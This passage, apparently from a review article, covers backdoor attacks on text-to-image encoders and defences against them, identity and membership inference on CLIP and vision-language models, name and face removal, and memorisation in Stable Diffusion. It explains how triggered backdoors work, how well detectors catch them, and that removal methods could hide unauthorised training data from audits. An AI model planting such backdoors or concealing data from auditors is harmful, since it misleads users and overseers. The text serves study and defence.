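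The whole-picture figures may be slightly too high. Chen and colleagues scored them by asking a vision model a yes-or-no question, such as whether the image showed a white teapot. An image that showed the teapot alongside the user's original scene could count as a success, although Struppek and colleagues would have called it a partial failure.

The attack also works on large encoders, because an attacker can leave their weights frozen and train small add-on layers instead. The three encoders have about 5.6 billion weights in total. With 11.4 million added weights, or 0.2% of that total, the whole-picture attack succeeded 99% of the time, and the FID on ordinary prompts rose only from 24.46 to 25.01.

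### Can a user detect or disarm the backdoor?

The simplest protection is to get the encoder from a trustworthy source, as Struppek and colleagues advise. If a file is supposed to be an exact copy of OpenAI's encoder, comparing it with the original will expose any change. This doesn't work for encoders that someone has legitimately retrained. Software could also scan prompts for non-Latin characters, but it would miss triggers that are emojis, acronyms or ordinary words. The group left open whether defences for other models could be adapted to image generators, and several teams have since built new defences.

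PEPPER, a defence by Chew and colleagues, leaves the backdoor in the model and tries to keep the trigger from reaching it. A language model rewords every prompt in a way that should still produce a similar-looking picture, and adds a few harmless details. For example, "beautiful car" becomes "metallic chariot". On 100 captions with a trigger, this cut the Darmstadt attack's success rate from 50–67% to zero. The rewording also changed the pictures, and the FID on clean captions worsened from 23.38 to 31.76. Combining PEPPER with T2IShield, an earlier defence that needs access to the model's internals, kept the FID below 24 and the attack's success rate at or below 1%.

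Both triggers in this test were unusual characters, one Oriya and one Armenian, which a rewrite in plain English removes almost automatically, so the result is little evidence of how well PEPPER handles backdoors triggered by ordinary words. PEPPER did worse against "latte coffee", an ordinary phrase used as the trigger in a different attack, which still worked at least 73% of the time.

Detection methods try to flag suspicious prompts instead. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *BlackMirror*, designed a method that needs only closed-box access. One model lists the objects in the prompt, and another lists those in the image. If something unexpected appears or something requested is missing, the system removes correctly drawn objects from the prompt and generates more images. An accidental oddity usually disappears when the prompt changes, whereas a backdoor's effect persists. In tests on Stable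 Diffusion v1.5, BlackMirror caught every triggered prompt for both types of Darmstadt backdoor. It also raised false alarms on 4% of clean prompts with the whole-prompt backdoor and 20% with the attribute backdoor. (A second table in the paper gives 28% for the latter, but the reported precision fits 20%.)

Half the prompts in this test contained a trigger, far more than a real service would receive. If one prompt in 1,000 had a trigger, BlackMirror would raise about 40 false alarms for each correct one with the whole-prompt backdoor, and about 200 with the attribute backdoor. Each check also requires generating several extra images.

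A defender with white-box access can look for signs of a backdoor while the model generates an image. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Normal Diffusion Dynamics for Backdoor Defense in Text-to-Image Models*, trained a small network on harmless prompts to predict how the diffusion model's internal state changes from one denoising step to the next. The system flags a prompt if the actual changes differ too much from the predicted ones. It then replaces each word in turn with a filler such as "the" and checks which replacement makes the process look normal again.

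They tested the method against the Darmstadt attack, with a Cyrillic o as the trigger, on 1,000 clean and 1,000 triggered prompts. On Stable Diffusion v1.5, it classified 98.2% of the prompts correctly, while four earlier defences scored between 62% and 96.2%. It also identified special-character triggers exactly in 96% of triggered prompts. On Stable Diffusion v3.5, whose diffusion model has a different architecture, detection accuracy fell to 91.2% and exact identification to 87.5%. The newer generator was also harder for the earlier defences, and the better of the two they tested on it reached 83.8%.

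## Can an image-text model reveal whose photos it was trained on, and can it forget them?

An image-text model can reveal that captioned photos of a person were in its training data. The evidence is good for small models that the Darmstadt group trained, but weaker for models trained on hundreds of millions of web images. Developers can stop such a model from matching a person's name to their face, but later work on image generators suggests that blocking access to memorised data doesn't delete it.

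### The attack on one person

The identity inference attack uses CLIP's ability to choose between captions. If the training data included photos of Anna Weber with her name in the captions, CLIP should match her face with her name more often than with other names. To test this, Anna or an attacker takes four steps:

1. Collect up to 30 photos of Anna and a list of 1,000 names that includes hers.
2. Insert every name into 21 prompt templates, such as "a photo of X" and "a person named X".
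3. For each template, have CLIP choose the best-matching name for every photo. The name it chooses most often is the template's answer.
4. Count the templates whose answer is "Anna Weber". This number is the score, S.

The verdict depends on a threshold τ:

verdict = yes if S ≥ τ, otherwise no (with τ = 1)

Suppose that with the template "a photo of X", CLIP chooses Anna's name for 11 photos, "Laura Miller" for eight and various other names for the remaining 11. Anna's name wins because CLIP chose it most often, even though it did so for fewer than half the photos. One such template out of 21 is enough for the attack to count Anna as part of the training data. A higher τ would reduce false positives, but the attack would also miss more people who are in the data.

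### How often the attack is right

To measure the attack, Hintersdorf and colleagues needed some people who were in the training data and some who were not. They had at least 30 photos each of 507 celebrities from FaceScrub, and when they searched the captions of LAION-400M for these names, they found all of them. They then added 18 European actors, who seemed less likely to appear on the mostly English-language websites the dataset was drawn from. Eight of these actors were absent. After excluding everyone who appeared 300 times or more, they had 144 people who were in the data and eight who were not.

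To get a larger group of people absent from the training data, the researchers trained their own CLIP models on Conceptual Captions, a smaller dataset whose publishers had replaced people's names with words such as "actor". They added captioned photos of 100 celebrities and left out another 100.

| | LAION-400M | Conceptual Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Image-caption pairs | 400 million | 2.8 million |
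| People present / absent | 144 / 8 | 100 / 100 |
| Training photos per person present | Fewer than 300 | 75 |
| True-positive rate (people present whom the attack finds) | Above 69% | Above 95% |
| False-positive rate (people absent whom the attack wrongly reports) | 0% | Below 1.8% |

These results are for attacks that used 30 photos. The number of photos of a person in the training data also matters. When Conceptual Captions contained ten photos of each person, the attack found about two in three people, and with one photo each it found 24.9% (for the ViT-B/32 model). On LAION-400M, it found about three in five of the people who appeared 25 to 50 times among the 400 million images. The largest of the three LAION models leaked the most, but size made no clear difference on Conceptual Captions.

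Hintersdorf and colleagues also report an accuracy of more than 70% on LAION-400M. This figure means little, because 144 of the 152 people were in the dataset, so answering yes for everyone would have been right 95% of the time.

### Would a positive result hold up in court?

Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest using the attack as evidence in court. Article 15 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation lets people ask a company for the data it holds about them, but the group doubts companies would search huge image collections to answer. They also note that several countries fined Clearview AI for scraping faces, and that the US Federal Trade Commission ordered the photo app company Everalbum to delete models trained on users' photos without consent.

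For such a use, the false-positive rate matters most, and a test on only eight people absent from the training data can't show that it is zero. If the true rate were 31%, the attack would still correctly report all eight as absent about one time in 20, so the 95% upper bound is about 31%. Attacking three models and repeating each attack with 20 random selections of photos doesn't lower that bound, because the eight people stay the same. The evidence from Conceptual Captions is better because it covers 100 absent people. If the attack wrongly reported two of them as present, the upper bound would be about 6%.

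A court could ask how much more likely a positive result is for someone whose photos are in the training data than for someone whose photos are not. On Conceptual Captions, with 75 training photos per person, it is at least about 53 times as likely (95 to 1.8). On LAION-400M, the results show only that it is at least about twice as likely (69 to 31).

The paper also argues from probability that false positives are very unlikely. If CLIP's predictions were random, the probability of predicting the right name would be 1/1,000 for one photo and (1/1,000)^k for k photos, or 1 in 10³³ for Anna's 11 photos. This calculation treats the photos as independent, but they all show the same face. If something about her face makes CLIP predict a certain name once, it will probably do so again. In the extreme case, where all the photos produce the same prediction, the chance of a false positive is 1/1,000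 for each template and up to 2.1% for all 21. The false-positive rates on Conceptual Captions are compatible with this figure, whereas under the paper's formula even one error among 100 people would be practically impossible.

The choice of names could raise the risk further. The group recommends names culturally similar to the real one, but its experiments used combinations of common US first names and surnames. A European actor's name could therefore stand out from the other 999, and CLIP might select it just because the face looks European. None of the eight absent actors produced this error, but eight is too few to rule it out.

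A negative result does not prove that a person's photos were absent from the training data. The attack missed up to 31% of the people in LAION-400M and three quarters of those with one photo in Conceptual Captions. It also cannot find photos whose captions leave out the person's name.

### What the group and others had warned about

Before they published identity inference, Hintersdorf, Struppek and Kersting criticised membership inference attacks for their false positives in *To Trust or Not To Trust Prediction Scores for Membership Inference Attacks* (2021). The three attacks they tested on image classifiers treat a confident prediction as a sign that an image was in the training data, and wrongly flagged between 39% and 60% of unseen images from the same datasets. One cause is that neural networks are often overconfident. In a test with dog photos, the classifier's highest score averaged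 0.998 for the false positives and 0.76 for the unseen images that the attack correctly rejected. Even random noise could produce false positives, and a GAN could generate an unlimited supply of them.

Label smoothing made the dog classifier less overconfident and cut the attacks' false-positive rates from about 40% to about 25%. This left the training data more exposed, as label smoothing also did with model inversion.

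Hintersdorf and colleagues wrote that evidence for a court would need high accuracy across different kinds of data and networks. Identity inference avoids the problem of overconfidence because it depends on which name fits best rather than on CLIP's confidence. But the group tested it only on celebrities and two datasets, so it falls short of their own standard.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) make a more basic objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained*. They argue that outsiders cannot measure the false-positive rate that matters in a lawsuit, which is the chance that the attack would wrongly indicate that the plaintiff's data were used if the company had trained the same model without them. Measuring it requires retraining the model many times without those data, which outsiders cannot do. Testing the attack on people known to be absent from the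 training data only shows how often it is wrong about other people, and the plaintiff might be unusual, with a face that happens to fit the name.

Publishing something can also influence the rest of the training data. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model trained without the Harry Potter books would still learn the name from reviews and encyclopedia articles. This is a smaller problem for identity inference, since a copy of Anna's photo on someone else's website is still a captioned photo of Anna. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, found that attacks often identify a group of similar images but not which of them was in the training data. Identity inference only has to identify the group, here all photos of one person. A positive result therefore doesn't show which photo the company used or where it came from, and a photographer could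 not use it to prove that the company copied a particular picture.

Zhang and colleagues consider three kinds of proof sound: extracting a substantial part of the data from the model, watermarking data before publication, and planting random "canaries". As a canary, a news site could add a random number to each article and later check whether the model assigns that number a higher probability than the alternatives. If the model was trained without it, the chance that the right number ranks among the top k of N possible numbers is at most k/N.

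The same idea could make identity inference more reliable. Anna could draw a username at random from 1,000 invented ones and use it in the captions of her photos. A model later trained without those captioned photos would have at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ranking that username first for her face, provided that she combines all photos and templates into a single ranking and the username doesn't spread to other content. The Darmstadt group did not test this design, and it would only work for photos she has not yet published.

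For now, identity inference is better suited to screening than to proof. A person or a regulator can use a positive result to decide where to ask further questions, and an access request under Article 15 requires no evidence.

### Membership inference on vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

Recent research has moved from CLIP to models such as LLaVA, which combine an image encoder with a language model and answer questions about pictures. Most studies measure attacks by AUC, the probability that an attack gives a randomly chosen training image a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

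Flawed test data made several attacks look much better than that. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Data Auditing in Large Vision-Language Models*, examined a widely used benchmark, VL-MIA/Flickr, whose training images date from before 2014 and whose unseen images date from after 2024. A small classifier given only the images, without access to the model under attack, told the two groups apart with an AUC of 0.991. In another check, one attack scored 0.91 even though both groups came from the training data and there was no difference in membership to detect. When Zhu and colleagues drew both groups at random from the same source, the attacks did only slightly better than chance. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) had already reported the same kind of flaw in tests of other foundation models.

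Miyamoto, Fan and colleagues (2025) confirmed the result in *OpenLVLM-MIA*, using a model trained entirely on public data so that they knew which images were in its training set. They matched 3,000 of those images with 3,000 similar ones from outside the set, and the leading attacks scored close to 0.5.

*Single-Sample Black-Box Membership Inference Attack against Vision-Language Models* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2026) still uses the flawed benchmark, VL-MIA/Flickr. Its attack asks a model to describe an image and uses a separate CLIP model to measure how well the description fits. The attack reaches an AUC of 0.821 against LLaVA-1.5, but older photos may be easier to describe, so this is weak evidence that it detects training images.

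The LAION-400M experiment has a similar flaw. All eight absent people were European actors whom the group had added, while at least 134 of the 144 people present came from FaceScrub. Labeling everyone from FaceScrub as present would identify at least 93% of those present with no false positives, compared with about 70% for the attack. The attack doesn't necessarily exploit this difference, since it has to select the right name from 1,000. But the Conceptual Captions experiment is the fairer test because both groups came from FaceScrub.

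Identity inference also has two advantages over attacks on single images, because it uses a set of photos and part of the original text, the name. Zhu and colleagues find that auditing can work when developers fine-tune a model on the same data several times, when the auditor has the original text, or when the auditor tests a set of images together. In *Membership Inference Attacks Against Vision-Language Models*, Hu, Li and colleagues (2025) report an AUC of only 0.567 with single examples from the data used to fine-tune LLaVA, but over 0.8 with sets of five.

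In *Membership Inference for Contrastive Pre-training Models with Text-only PII Queries*, Cheng, Ding and colleagues (2026) object that the Darmstadt attack requires an auditor to send photos of a person's face to a model that may not be trustworthy. Their method for testing whether a person was in CLIP's training data needs only the person's name, but it requires white-box access to the model. It adjusts an image of random noise until the image's embedding matches the name's, then repeats this from other starting points. If the results are unusually close to the name and to each other, compared with results for gibberish names, the method classifies the person as present in the training data. In tests on 100 people who were in the data and 100 who were not, it was right more than 90% of the time for CLIP models with ResNet image encoders, but only 68% to 69% of the time for ViT-B/32.

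Cheng and colleagues also ran the Darmstadt attack with three photos per person, and it found only about 40% of the people in the training data. This comparison is doubtful because the attack did no better with 75 training photos per person than with one, whereas the Darmstadt group saw a large improvement. The figures are also inconsistent. For ResNet-50 with one training photo per person, the reported precision and recall imply an accuracy of 61% if equal numbers of people were in and out of the training data, but the paper gives 68%.

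### Removing a name or a face

A company that agrees to remove Anna's data could train a new model without her photos, but that is expensive. *Defending Our Privacy With Backdoors* (Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues, 2023) proposes a faster method that reuses the teacher-student technique from the backdoor attack, with the person's name as the trigger and a neutral word such as "human" as the target.

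For example, the caption "A boat on a lake" becomes "A boat Joe Biden a lake" for the student and "A boat human a lake" for the teacher. The group also adds the term ‖θ̃ − θ‖ to the backdoor attack's loss to keep the student's weights θ̃ close to the original weights θ.

The group tested the method on people whom the identity inference attack had found in CLIP models trained on LAION-400M. After the group trained the models with the method for a few minutes, the attack found none of these people, even when 64 names were removed at once. For ViT-B/32, accuracy on everyday image categories fell by 0.05 percentage points, compared with 0.68 points without the added term.

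Removing faces is harder. Hintersdorf and colleagues suggest this is because a face changes with angle, light and age, while a name is always spelled the same way, and because the embeddings of different faces lie close together. The group trained the image encoder to give every photo of a person the same embedding, the average for many celebrities' faces. About 30 photos per person were enough, and the method also worked on photos not used in the retraining. The attack failed when the group removed one or two faces, but it identified some people again as the number grew. Removing 64 faces lowered accuracy on everyday categories by 4.73 points. When the group removed people from both encoders, the attack identified no one, however many people they had removed.

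These results show that the method defeats the identity inference attack, but not that the model has forgotten the person. The group offers no formal guarantee and expects that a nickname, such as "Terminator" for Arnold Schwarzenegger, could get around name removal. The method also creates a problem for audits, because a company could use it to hide the names of people whose photos it had used without permission, and those people's identity inference tests would then come back negative.

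### Why switching off neurons does not delete an image

Research on image generators shows that hiding a training image can be very different from deleting it. When prompted with some captions from its training data, Stable Diffusion v1.4 reproduces the original image almost exactly. In *Finding NeMo* (2024), Hintersdorf, Struppek and colleagues traced this copying to a few neurons in the cross-attention layers, through which the prompt influences the picture. For exact copies, the median was four neurons per image, and for 28 prompts a single neuron accounted for the copying. Switching these neurons off reduced the typical similarity to the training image from 0.83 to 0.09, with little effect on other pictures. Switching off random neurons made almost no difference.

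The group presented this as a permanent remedy, but several of the same researchers later showed that it was not. In *Finding Dori*, Kowalczuk, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2026) used gradients to adjust the prompt's embedding directly until the model reproduced the training image. After treatment with NeMo, the original captions still reproduced 20% of the memorised images, and the adjusted embeddings reproduced 99%. With Wanda, another method that removes selected weights, the figures were 0% and 72%.

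A long enough search can make a generator draw almost any picture, so the researchers also tested images that the model had not memorised. The same 50 steps of adjustment reproduced at most 2% of these, and reliable copies took more than 500 steps. The search requires the original image and access to the model's weights, so it shows that the image is still in the weights, but not that someone without them could discover it.

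Kowalczuk and colleagues conclude that memorised images are spread across the model, so they propose retraining all its weights. During training, they keep searching for embeddings that make the model reproduce a memorised image, and teach it to respond with similar pictures that are not copies. Afterwards, their search recovered only 2% of the images, and the quality of other pictures did not drop. The method only works if the developer already knows which images the model has memorised. The 2% comes from the same kind of search that guided the retraining, so a different attack might recover more.

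Two methods for removing whole concepts from image generators also failed this test: 97% and 98% of the images were still recoverable. Kowalczuk and colleagues suspect these methods fail because they work from a single prompt or variations of it. Name removal in CLIP also relies on one trigger, the exact name, and the group tested it only with an attack that uses the same name. A harder test would search for other text embeddings that the model still matches with the person's face after the name is removed.
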